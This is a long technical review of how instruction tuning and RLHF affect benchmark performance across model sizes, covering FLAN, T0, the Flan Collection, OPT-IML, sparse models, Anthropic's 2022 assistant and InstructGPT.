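Gong and colleagues trained this 226-million-parameter model as a baseline for their own pretraining method. After tuning on T0's data, it averaged 49.4 on the 11 test datasets, close to the 51.0 of the 3-billion-parameter T0. Both models did well on StoryCloze and CoPA but stayed near chance on ANLI, Winogrande, HellaSwag and WiC. Gong and colleagues did not test their model without tuning, so its gain is unknown, but an untuned model of this size would probably have been near chance on every dataset.

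Their method, METRO, uses a second, smaller network to replace some words in a passage with plausible alternatives. The main model learns to detect the replacements and restore the original text. After T0's tuning, a METRO model with 256 million parameters averaged 54.2, compared with 51.3 for a model of the same size that was pretrained on the same data by filling gaps. The METRO model also beat the 3-billion-parameter T0. BLOOMZ shows that a small model can gain without T5's kind of pretraining, but these results support Webson and colleagues' view that the pretraining method affects how well a small model does after tuning.

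The best evidence comparing tuned and untuned models of the same size below one billion parameters comes from dialogue tasks. Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU*, used two sizes of BART, an encoder-decoder model, with 139 million and 406 million parameters. They split 46 tasks in three different ways, each time training on 40 and testing on the other six. Wei and colleagues had wanted to do this kind of rotation but had not carried it out.

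Before tuning, the two models scored almost the same. Tuning on dialogue tasks raised the smaller model's average by 6.5 points and the larger one's by 13.3. Some of the test tasks were close to the training tasks, so this was a weaker test of generalization than FLAN's. In one of the three divisions, for instance, the models were trained to say whether a given intent was present and then tested on classifying a speaker's intent.

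A separate comparison avoids some of this overlap. Albalak and colleagues tested a 406-million-parameter BART that other researchers had tuned on an extended version of T0's general collection, with no special emphasis on dialogue. It beat the untuned model on 14 of the 18 test tasks. Its classification accuracy was 14.5 points higher than the untuned model's, which was about 25%, but it gained almost nothing on tasks that required writing text. The collection consisted mostly of classification tasks, and summarization was its only writing task.

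The BART study is also a source for the claim that instructions help small models by only about 2%. That figure is narrower than the gains above because it measures only the effect of adding a description of the task to the start of the input. According to a workshop version of the study, *An Exploration of Methods for Zero-shot Transfer in Small Language Models* (2022), every input already ended with an answer template, a phrase that indicates the task and leaves a space for the answer.

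This small benefit was inconsistent across models and tasks. Instructions improved the 139-million-parameter model by 3% on writing tasks but made it 1% worse on classification, while the 406-million-parameter model gained 4% on classification and lost 2% on writing. Albalak and colleagues contrast the overall 2% gain with FLAN's losses in small models, but those losses are relative to models with no tuning, so the gains of 6.5 and 13.3 points are the closer equivalent.

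### Which part of FLAN's result held up

Instruction tuning generally made FLAN's small models worse at new tasks, but that didn't happen in these experiments. Tuning improved average performance in decoder-only models from 560 million parameters upwards and in encoder-decoder models as small as 139 million. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always make models below about 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks. These results don't show that the loss Google measured was an error, because the untuned models in the later experiments had so little accuracy to lose.

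FLAN's other finding, that larger models gain more, did recur. T0's average gain was about 8 points at 3 billion parameters and 18 at 11 billion, the larger BART gained twice as much as the smaller one, and BLOOMZ's advantage over BLOOM grew with size. In the BART experiment, and on Winogrande for BLOOM, the untuned scores hardly changed with size, so any increase in the gain came from the tuned models' scores. Larger base models may have had more ability that they could not use in response to instructions until they were tuned. On HumanEval, where larger BLOOM models could already use more of their ability without tuning, the gain did not increase with size.

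## The Flan Collection: more tasks at every model size

T0 and BLOOMZ showed that small models can gain from instruction tuning, but neither experiment tested Wei and colleagues' explanation for FLAN's losses, which was that about 40 tasks had filled the small models' capacity. Testing it requires tuning models of several sizes on both small and large numbers of tasks. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment at Google in *The Flan Collection*. Their full collection has 1,836 tasks and combines FLAN's original tasks, T0's tasks and Super-Natural Instructions with some dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning.

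### A test of the capacity explanation

The base models were five sizes of the T5 version that T0 had used: Small (80 million parameters), Base (250 million), Large (780 million), XL (3 billion) and XXL (11 billion). Longpre and colleagues tuned each on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full set. Every run included the same eight held-in tasks, four on question answering and four on entailment. The main held-out test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Guessing scores about 25% on it.

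If capacity is the limit, held-in scores should eventually fall as the number of tasks grows, because each new task leaves less capacity for the held-in ones. Held-out scores should rise while the model still has room to learn how to follow instructions in general, and then fall. In larger models, both declines should begin at a larger number of tasks.

The results went in the predicted direction. Held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though the larger models peaked later and lost less. MMLU scores rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the number of tasks. Only T5-Small got its best MMLU score with fewer than the full set of tasks.

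But the limit appeared at a much smaller size than FLAN's losses suggest. T5-Base, with 250 million parameters, was still improving at 1,836 tasks, or about 136,000 parameters per task. FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model had 200 million per task, roughly 1,500 times as many. If 1,836 tasks didn't exhaust the smaller model's capacity, it's hard to see how 40 could have exhausted the larger one's.

The number of tasks exaggerates how much the models had to learn. Super-Natural Instructions supplies 1,554 of the 1,836 tasks, but when Longpre and colleagues removed it from an evenly weighted mixture, the MMLU score of a 3-billion-parameter model fell only from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing the 193 tasks from T0's collection lowered it to 44.7. Many of the 1,554 tasks probably taught the model little that the other tasks did not. But even without them, the collection has about seven times as many tasks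 as FLAN's size comparison, and T5-Base is 32 times smaller than the FLAN model.

Held-in scores may also fall because the model sees fewer examples of each held-in task. Adding tasks has this effect unless training lasts longer, and a small model may need more examples than a large one to learn the same thing. The decline is therefore weaker evidence for a capacity limit than it first appears.

MMLU was also less strictly held out than FLAN's test tasks, because the tuning data included multiple-choice science exams. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with similar questions, which helped FLAN's small models too.

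Once again, the untuned models also scored too close to chance for tuning to lower their scores much. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, Shen, Hou and colleagues (2024) tuned the same five sizes of T5 on all 1,836 tasks and published scores from before and after tuning. Before tuning, all five scored between 25% and 27% on MMLU, which is about chance. Afterwards, the smallest scored 28.7% and the largest 52.6%. The experiment shows that a large number of tasks did not stop small models from gaining, but it could not have detected a loss like FLAN's.

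Losses from instruction tuning may be easier to find in extremely small models. *CLASS-IT* (2025) studied decoder-only models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the researchers then fine-tuned the models on specific tasks, but the benefit was less apparent in zero-shot tests of grammar and factual knowledge. The researchers suggest that tuning changes the output probabilities of models this small more than those of larger models, and weakens their general language ability.

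### How much the data matter at one size

Longpre and colleagues also held model size at 3 billion parameters and varied the tuning data. The table gives accuracy for models tuned on the full collection, on versions of it that each lacked one ingredient, and on older collections. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench.

| Tuning data | Held-in, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot |
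|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2022 collection | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 |
| Without balancing of sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| FLAN's 2021 collection | 68.4 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 |
| T0's collection, extended | 70.5 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 |
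| Super-Natural Instructions | 50.3 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 |

Replacing the 2021 collection with the 2022 one raised the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.9 points. For comparison, in the runs by Shen and colleagues, going from 780 million to 3 billion parameters with the same data added 5.6 points to the few-shot score. On zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, however, the 2021 collection did slightly better.

Reversed tasks, such as writing the question for a given answer, contributed most to the MMLU score. Without them it fell by 8.6 points, while the held-in score did not change. This matters for FLAN's result, because a model that does well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones looks as if it has run out of capacity. Here the model lost much of its ability to generalize because the data changed, while its capacity stayed the same. It still scored far above an untuned T5, so instruction tuning still helped,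 but by less.

At 3 billion parameters, a model trained on both zero-shot and few-shot prompts did better at each than a model trained on that type alone. Longpre and colleagues had expected the mixed model to do a little worse at each, particularly if it was small. This is another result that a tight capacity limit would not predict. Making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot raised zero-shot performance substantially.

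The last ingredient, balancing, sets how often training draws on each source. Without it, scores fell on every test, by 4.9 points on zero-shot MMLU. Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time to see which mattered, then chose the proportions partly by judgment.

An outside evaluation supports the main result for T5. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested publicly released models on five problem-solving benchmarks. Flan-T5, the tuned version of T5, scored an average of 29.2 points higher than T5 at 3 billion parameters and 29.5 points higher at 11 billion. Untuned T5 hardly improved with size, and the smallest Flan-T5 did better than the largest T5.

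Those large gains do not carry over to other data and base models. Chia and colleagues also tested Alpaca-LoRA, which tunes Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by GPT-3. It gained 0.4 points on MMLU at 7 billion parameters and 0.6 at 30 billion. The base models already scored about 35% and 58%, so they could apply more of what they had learned without tuning, and the tuning data were also very different. Dolly V2, a 12-billion-parameter model tuned on 15,000 examples written by people, scored 0.7 points lower on average than its base model.

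Flan-T5 also did not write well, despite its high benchmark scores. Chia and colleagues had ChatGPT grade answers to writing prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 averaged 2.58 for relevance. Flan-Alpaca, a T5 model of the same size tuned on the GPT-3 data, averaged 3.51, although it did worse on problem solving.

### OPT-IML: decoder-only models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters

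In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) at Meta tuned OPT, a family of decoder-only models similar to GPT-3, whose architecture is closer to FLAN's than T5's is. They assembled 1,991 tasks from eight collections, including FLAN's and T0's. Tuning used about 2 billion tokens, eight times FLAN's total, and 5% of the training data was ordinary pretraining text.

The table shows scores before and after tuning on all 1,991 tasks. RAFT is a set of practical text-classification problems.

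| Parameters | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, five-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, three-shot | RAFT, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 23.5 → 34.9 | 25.9 → 29.5 | 27.9 → 26.5 | 49.1 → 55.9 |
| 30 billion | 24.2 → 46.3 | 26.1 → 43.2 | 28.4 → 30.9 | 59.1 → 69.3 |
| 175 billion | 27.3 → 49.1 | 34.2 → 47.1 | 30.2 → 35.7 | 63.2 → 79.3 |

The smallest model lost 1.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard but gained on the other tests. The gain grew with each increase in model size on BIG-Bench Hard and RAFT, but on MMLU it was no larger at 175 billion parameters than at 30 billion.

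Iyer and colleagues write that they did not see FLAN's pattern, in which instruction tuning harmed small models and helped large ones. They base this on their 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, which both gained over 20 points on average on FLAN's test tasks. But 30 billion is between the sizes of the FLAN models that got worse and those that improved, so a gain at that size is compatible with FLAN's result. The 1.3-billion model is better evidence against FLAN's pattern, although it too scored at chance on MMLU before tuning, and its tuning data included other question-answering tasks.

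The FLAN comparison had mixed the effect of tuning with that of the prompt. Iyer and colleagues also separated the two, by testing both versions of OPT with GPT-3's prompts and with instructions. The table shows zero-shot results for the 30-billion-parameter model. Each instruction score is an average over several wordings, which come from T0's prompts for StoryCloze and from FLAN's for the other tests.

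| Test | Untuned, GPT-3 prompt | Tuned, GPT-3 prompt | Untuned, instructions | Tuned, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 80.3 | 80.1 | 55.5 | 90.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 57.2 | 50.6 | 45.5 | 76.7 |
| Winogrande | 69.7 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.1 | 45.5 | 27.4 | 54.4 |
| RTE | 58.1 | 83.8 | 53.0 | 75.4 |

Whether tuning seems to help or hurt can depend on the prompt. On OpenBookQA, the tuned model was 6.6 points worse than the untuned one with the GPT-3 prompt and 31.2 points better with instructions. On Winogrande, the same tuned model was 3.7 points better under T0's method, which gives both models instructions, and 9.8 points worse under FLAN's, which gives the untuned model the GPT-3 prompt.

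The difference in prompts could therefore explain much of FLAN's losses, though Iyer and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on a small model. Prompts don't explain all of tuning's effects, since tuning raised the RTE score by more than 20 points with either kind of prompt.

Prompts also affect how the gain varies with size. Over 14 tasks with GPT-3-style prompts and no examples, tuning added 7.1 points at 30 billion parameters and 6.8 at 175 billion. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the gains were 3.9 and 0.4. On FLAN's instructions, the larger model gained 25.1 points and the smaller one 21.7. The larger model mostly gained the ability to work from an instruction without examples.

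Tuning could still sharply lower a large model's scores. On MultiWoZ, where a model must track a customer's requests during a conversation, the five-shot score fell from 87.6 to 40.0 at 30 billion parameters and from 79.9 to 59.0 at 175 billion. The score measures overlap with a reference answer, so some of the loss may reflect the form of the answers. In another experiment, adding a small amount of dialogue data lowered scores on several tasks because the model stopped following the required format.

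Iyer and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024 at 30 billion parameters. Scores on new tasks rose, and scores on the held-in tasks stayed the same. This fits the trend in T5, where adding tasks hurt performance less in the larger models.

Comparing the two projects also suggests that much depends on things other than size. On zero-shot MMLU, a T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 50.3 after tuning on the Flan Collection, slightly more than the tuned OPT with 175 billion. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the OPT project's tasks also appear in their collection, so the choice of tasks can't explain much of this result. T5 was pretrained on more than five times as many tokens as OPT, and the models also differ in architecture and in the wording and format of their prompts.

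### Sparse models: capacity without more computation

An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A larger dense model can therefore store more of what it learns and also does more computation on each token, so comparing only sizes doesn't show which of the two helps. Researchers can separate the two effects with mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models.

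The sparse models that Shen and colleagues tuned resemble T5, except that every other layer has a set of parallel networks, called experts, in place of a single network. Most of the models have 64 or 128 experts in each of these layers. A small network called the router assigns each token to only one or two experts, so the model can have many times more parameters with about the same computation per token.

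The table compares dense T5 models with sparse models that do the same amount of computation per token, measured in billions of operations. All the sparse models use the same routing method. The scores are few-shot results on MMLU before and after tuning on the 1,836 tasks.

| Computation per token | Dense parameters | Dense score | Sparse parameters | Sparse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 80 million | 26.7 → 28.7 | 0.3 billion | 25.3 → 34.1 |
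| 0.3 | 250 million | 25.7 → 35.6 | 1.3 billion | 25.0 → 42.7 |
| 1.0 | 780 million | 25.1 → 44.7 | 9.2 billion | 23.4 → 48.3 |
| 3.6 | 3 billion | 25.3 → 50.3 | 17.4 billion | 26.7 → 52.1 |

The sparse models gained more at every level of computation. Their advantage was about 7 points at the smallest size and 8 at the next, but only 0.4 at the largest in the table. One would expect this pattern if a shortage of parameters holds back small models more than large ones.

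Shen and colleagues report much bigger differences in an average over several benchmarks, where the smallest sparse model gained 15.0 points and the smallest dense one gained 2.4. That average is a misleading measure of what tuning achieved. On BIG-Bench Hard, tuning raised the sparse model's score from 0.1 to 29.2 and the dense model's from 26.7 to 29.1. The grading required an exact match, so the untuned sparse model probably scored near zero because it was not producing answers in a usable form.

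On MMLU, extra parameters sometimes partly made up for less computation. The smallest sparse model has about as many total parameters as T5-Base and came within 1.5 points of it with a fifth of the computation per token. But another sparse model, with 3.5 billion parameters and the same computation per token as T5-Base, scored 38.0 after tuning, while the dense T5 with 3 billion parameters, which does twelve times as much computation, scored 50.3.

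Shen and colleagues also found that adding experts brought diminishing returns, and that adding tuning tasks improved performance more than adding experts did. If room to store the tasks had been the main constraint, extra experts should have helped more.

A final experiment tested whether instruction tuning has to change the experts. The team tuned two sparse models with 1.3 billion parameters, most of them in the experts, while keeping the experts fixed. MMLU scores dropped only from 40.0 to 38.3 in one model and from 40.1 to 39.6 in the other, so the models did nearly as well without storing new learning in their experts. The extra parameters probably helped mainly through what was stored in them during pretraining, which instruction tuning made easier to use.

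## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: losses in small models, gains in large ones

The instruction-tuning experiments that followed FLAN mostly found gains in small models. But the best-known study of preference training, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, found that RLHF made small models worse on benchmarks and the two largest better. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern a few months earlier in an experiment that did not change the models' parameters.

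### A prompt that lowered small models' coding scores

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested how far a prompt alone could make a base model behave like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Their prompt contained about 4,600 words of invented conversations, 14 in total, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it before the team had built any tests, and they did not optimize it.

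The team used seven decoder-only models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. All seven had trained on 400 billion tokens, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly than comparing Google's models, whose pretraining data grew with their parameters. For programming tests, the team used versions trained on another 100 billion tokens of Python code.

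On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two similar tests of writing Python functions, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. Askell and colleagues thought the prompt had confused the small models.

This result matters for explaining the later losses from RLHF. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the small models can't have forgotten how to program, and there was no reward model to mislead them. They must have had trouble with the input itself. The 14 conversations filled most of the models' 8,192-token context window. The team had also reworded each problem as a request within a conversation, to which the assistant replies that it has already tested the function. Either change could have hurt a small model's performance, and the experiment did not test them separately.

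The pattern did not hold on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The prompt lowered every model's score slightly, with no significant difference by size. The team presented the passage as a story that the assistant was telling, so the model only had to continue a text. Small models may have lost no more than large ones because there was no real request to misread. The official version of the test has typos and odd spacing, and switching to a cleaner version changed the scores much more than the prompt did.

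### How Anthropic trained the assistant

A long prompt takes up space and computation in every conversation. Askell and colleagues therefore developed context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. In practice, the 52-billion-parameter model supplied the target probabilities for every size. The largest model thus learned to imitate itself with the prompt, while the small ones learned to imitate a far larger model.

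Bai and colleagues started their RLHF runs from models distilled in this way. Most of their experiments used about 140,000 comparisons between replies. For about 96,000 of these, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful reply. For the other 44,000, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower.

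Anthropic trained the policies on about half a million prompts. About 137,000 came from the crowdworkers' conversations, and a large language model generated the rest. The learning rate was one hundredth of the pretraining rate, and each reply was capped at 128 tokens. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into its reinforcement learning to protect benchmark performance, but Anthropic did not.

### The tax and the bonus

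The team compared each RLHF model with the plain language model of the same size on seven benchmarks, so the measured gain includes the effects of both context distillation and reinforcement learning.

After RLHF, average zero-shot accuracy fell in the small models and rose in the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. The two large models' few-shot scores stayed about the same. Bai and colleagues call the losses in small models severe and the improvements in large ones modest, but they give the scores only as graphs.

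Anthropic's researchers place the change from losses to gains at about 10 billion parameters. The nearest sizes they tested were 2.7 billion and 13 billion, so the change could lie anywhere between them. For FLAN, it came between 8 billion and 68 billion. The two ranges overlap, but the training was so different that the overlap may be a coincidence.

The seven benchmarks do not all ask for the same kind of answer, as the table shows.

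| Benchmark | Task | Options listed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Yes |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | Yes |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | Yes |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions | Yes, and the answer is only a letter |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a passage | No |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | No |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | No, and several answers can count as correct |

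In the zero-shot tests, RLHF improved the large models' scores on every benchmark except TriviaQA. The gains included HellaSwag and LAMBADA, so they did not depend entirely on lists of answer options.

The team found the same pattern in programming. They applied the ordinary RLHF for conversation, whose data contained almost no code, to models already trained on Python. HumanEval scores generally fell in the small models and rose in the large ones. The 3-billion-parameter model is missing because its training was unstable, so the switch from losses to gains in programming could have come anywhere between 810 million and 13 billion parameters.

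At 52 billion parameters, the team also checked whether the gain depended on the sampling settings. They tried ten combinations of settings for the tuned and untuned models and kept the best result for each number of attempts. The tuned model did better at every number of attempts they tested, up to 100. RLHF therefore had not just improved the first answer by making the samples less varied, as tuning seems to have done for Gemma-4 31B on WebShop.

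### Why the large models' gain disappeared with examples

The large RLHF models outperformed the base models zero-shot but lost that lead when both received worked examples. Such examples show a base model what kind of answer a test requires and in what form. This suggests that the zero-shot gain came mainly from understanding the request better, since new knowledge should have preserved the lead.

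The programming results support this reading. The prompt of sample conversations, which included a couple of coding examples, improved the untuned 52-billion-parameter model slightly more than RLHF did. The base model was thus already capable of most of what RLHF added on this test.

The feedback was also a poor source of facts. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check claims, and found that workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Training on such judgments can teach a model what people want from an answer but is unlikely to teach it much about subjects such as history or chemistry.

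Another possibility is that RLHF added some ability but also made the models worse at learning from examples, and that the two effects cancelled out. The averages can't rule this out.

TriviaQA fits the main explanation fairly well, because a trivia question is hard to misread. FLAN's large gain on the same test probably came from learning the expected form of answer, but Anthropic's prompt begins with "Q:", which already indicates a short answer. RLHF may even have made short answers less natural for the models, since it trained them to reply in conversation and the test accepts bare names such as "My Fair Lady".

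Bai and colleagues write that a fully helpful model should do as well with an instruction alone as an untuned model does with examples. They say their models had improved at understanding requests but were still very far from this standard. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap in scores between prompts with no examples and prompts with 50.

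### Feedback from a 52-billion-parameter model

The team noted that their comparison may be biased because almost all the replies that crowdworkers judged came from 52-billion-parameter models. A small policy writes quite different replies, which the reward model may score less accurately, leaving more errors for the policy to exploit.

The training runs give some support to this idea. Smaller models were generally harder to train stably, and the team cut some runs short. They thought the instability probably arose because small models' replies looked so unlike the reward model's training data.

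However, RLHF did make small models better conversation partners while their benchmark scores fell. Crowdworkers' preferences in head-to-head comparisons showed that it improved even models more than fifty times smaller than the one that had produced the data. The reward signal was good enough for its intended purpose, though it could still have damaged abilities that the conversations did not use.

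Using a smaller reward model did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment, the team trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, and these policies eventually did poorly when the 52-billion-parameter reward model judged them. But the smaller reward models had learned from the same comparisons, so the experiment tested the size of the reward model, not the source of the feedback. To test the source directly, the team would have had to collect new comparisons between replies from the small models, which it did not do.

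The source of the feedback is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2021 prompt lowered small models' coding scores without any feedback. Context distillation also favoured the largest model, and some of the losses could have occurred at that stage, before reinforcement learning began. Askell and colleagues found that distillation alone slightly lowered LAMBADA scores for models of every size.

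### Multiple-choice questions with listed options

Bai and colleagues also warn that listing the answer options in the prompt tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. As a result, accuracy on some tests seemed to jump suddenly at a certain size, an effect they call arguably misleading.

Listing the answer options affects how scores rise with size, but it does not by itself make RLHF look harmful, because the untuned models were tested in the same format. If the format pushed a small untuned model down to chance, its score had almost no room to fall further, as with untuned T5 on MMLU. The format would then have hidden losses in small models, and most of the measured tax would have come from the three benchmarks without listed options.

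The format may have exaggerated the gain for the large models. If a 13-billion-parameter model is just beginning to make use of listed options, slightly better reading of the prompt could raise its score by many points without any change in its knowledge of science. Testing the same models without the lists would show how much of the gain depended on the format.

### Narrow outputs and rigid tests

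Reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs, so the tuned model may assign a very low probability to every answer in a test with fixed choices. It still ranks one answer highest, but the ranking depends on differences between tiny probabilities and may be a poor measure of what the model knows.

Bai and colleagues first measured gender bias by having models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a", but RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as untuned ones to use a gendered word. Comparing male and female words would have produced mostly noise, so the team rewrote the test to ask for the occupation instead.

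On a benchmark, the same effect would pull a tuned model's score towards chance. It therefore can't explain why the large models improved, and their real gain may have been larger than the measured one. It could explain some of the small models' losses, but only if tuning narrowed their outputs more or made them worse at handling the format.

Some evidence suggests that tuning narrows small models more than large ones. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared base and tuned models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 families. Tuning reduced uncertainty less in the larger models. But the smallest model had 4 billion parameters, and stories are very different from multiple-choice questions.

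*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports two losses in a single small model, one real and one caused by a scoring error. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B with a form of DPO and tested it on questions about company filings. Partway through training, the model's accuracy at extracting details from a filing appeared to fall to 61.6%. The scoring program required an exact match, so it rejected answers that differed from the reference only in whether they used "Item 1" or "1". When the scoring accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%.

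On another task, choosing one of five labels for a query, accuracy fell by 30 points by the end of training, and this was not a scoring error. The preference data favoured long, detailed answers and contained no examples of this task. Yuan did not test other sizes, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would have kept the ability.

### The suggestion that large models forget less

Bai and colleagues expected that large models kept their benchmark performance after the new training partly because they resist forgetting. They cited earlier research in which larger models learned more efficiently from fine-tuning and were much less vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting. In their view, being helpful and harmless is just another skill, and a large model can learn many skills without one damaging another.

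One of their experiments fits this view, although it tested reward models, not policies. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so the team varied how much weight training gave to each. The 52-billion-parameter reward model was better at learning both goals together than the 13-million-parameter one. Raising the weight on harmlessness tenfold lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by only 1.5%, compared with 7.4% for the smaller model.

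The team did not measure forgetting in the policies, so the benchmark losses in small models could reflect forgetting, confusion about the format or both. RLHF made the team's Python-trained models worse at predicting the text of answers on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, but better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. Worse text prediction therefore does not by itself show that a model has lost a useful ability.

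### The lack of a replication

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with the same feedback and training on models both well below and well above 10 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review of how safety-related properties change with model size, cites only the two Anthropic papers as evidence for a tax that shrinks with size.

Several studies cover part of the ground:

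- *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) used Anthropic's preference data to train three Pythia models with 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It measured trustworthiness instead of general ability, and all three models are below the size at which Anthropic saw a bonus.
- *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found substantial losses on question answering, reading comprehension and translation. They grew as training pushed the reward higher, so a comparison of sizes may also depend on how far each model's training went.
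- *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports about 240 runs on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. Which training method did best changed with model size, and also with how strictly the researchers matched answers. The largest model had 7 billion parameters.

OpenAI applied RLHF to a much larger model than Anthropic did, with 175 billion parameters, and found benchmark losses, though its data and training were different. Large size therefore does not guarantee that RLHF will improve benchmark scores.

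### A warning about research on small models

Bai and colleagues inferred from their results that safety research using only small models could reach wrong conclusions about large ones. A team that had stopped at 2.7 billion parameters would have concluded that training a model to be helpful and harmless reduces its general ability. The team might then have expected developers to resist such training, or worked on a problem that the 13-billion-parameter model did not have.

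Small models can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making safety seem to require too little effort. Canale considers the effort needed to keep a model safe when there are several kinds of risk, each requiring effort that grows as a power of model size. The kind whose required effort grows slowest can account for most of the total in small models, but the kind whose effort grows fastest always dominates once models are large enough.

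Suppose the harm from one risk is 10 × N^0.5 and the harm from another is 0.1 × N^1.5, where N is model size in some unit. The total harm is about 10 at N = 1 and 200 at N = 100, a twentyfold increase. Someone who expected another twentyfold increase between N = 100 and N = 10,000 would predict a total of about 4,000, but it would be 101,000.

This argument applies only if the losses in capability follow such curves and add together. Anthropic's benchmark results can't follow one, because a loss that follows a power law with a positive coefficient never becomes a gain. Canale therefore recommends treating the effect on capability as something that can be positive or negative. To predict how preference training will affect a large model, a developer then has to measure the effect at several sizes, including some close to that model's size.

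## InstructGPT: a capability cost at 175 billion parameters and its remedies

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by applying RLHF to GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. On several benchmarks the largest model's scores fell the most, although people strongly preferred its answers to those of the base model. These findings are the main evidence against Anthropic's results, which suggested that RLHF barely lowers large models' benchmark scores.

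### Which model people preferred

About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the first, supervised stage of training and then ranked the models' outputs. Most of the prompts for the rankings came from outside developers who used OpenAI's models through its API. The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored outputs from policies of all three sizes, which makes the effect of policy size easier to see.

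OpenAI then tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

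The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. But the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, or when OpenAI hired new labelers who had produced none of the training data.

The small InstructGPT beat the large GPT-3 on user preference but scored far lower on benchmarks. With examples in the prompt, it scored 55.9 on HellaSwag, compared with 79.1 for the large GPT-3. It also scored lower than its own base model on French-to-English translation, at 27.7 compared with 31.4. Whether RLHF improved this small model therefore depends on whether improvement is measured by users' preferences or by benchmark scores.

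Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on two collections of benchmark tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Classification and question answering dominate such collections but made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### What the benchmarks lost at each size

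The table shows few-shot scores before and after RLHF without any remedy. HellaSwag uses accuracy, translation uses BLEU, and the three reading tests use F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and a reference answer.

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 55.0 → 53.0 | 67.7 → 67.1 | 79.1 → 75.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions on a passage) | 58.9 → 48.1 | 62.3 → 52.3 | 69.8 → 52.0 |
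| QuAC (a series of questions on a passage) | 36.0 → 31.8 | 41.8 → 40.6 | 45.4 → 36.0 |
| DROP (reasoning about details in a passage) | 25.4 → 21.6 | 30.1 → 27.1 | 35.3 → 27.8 |
| French to English | 31.4 → 21.7 | 35.5 → 30.0 | 39.9 → 26.6 |

Every model lost points on all five tests in the table, with the 6-billion-parameter model losing the least on each and the 175-billion-parameter model the most. The largest model lost about a quarter of its score on SQuAD, and its final score was lower than the 6-billion-parameter model's on three of the tests.

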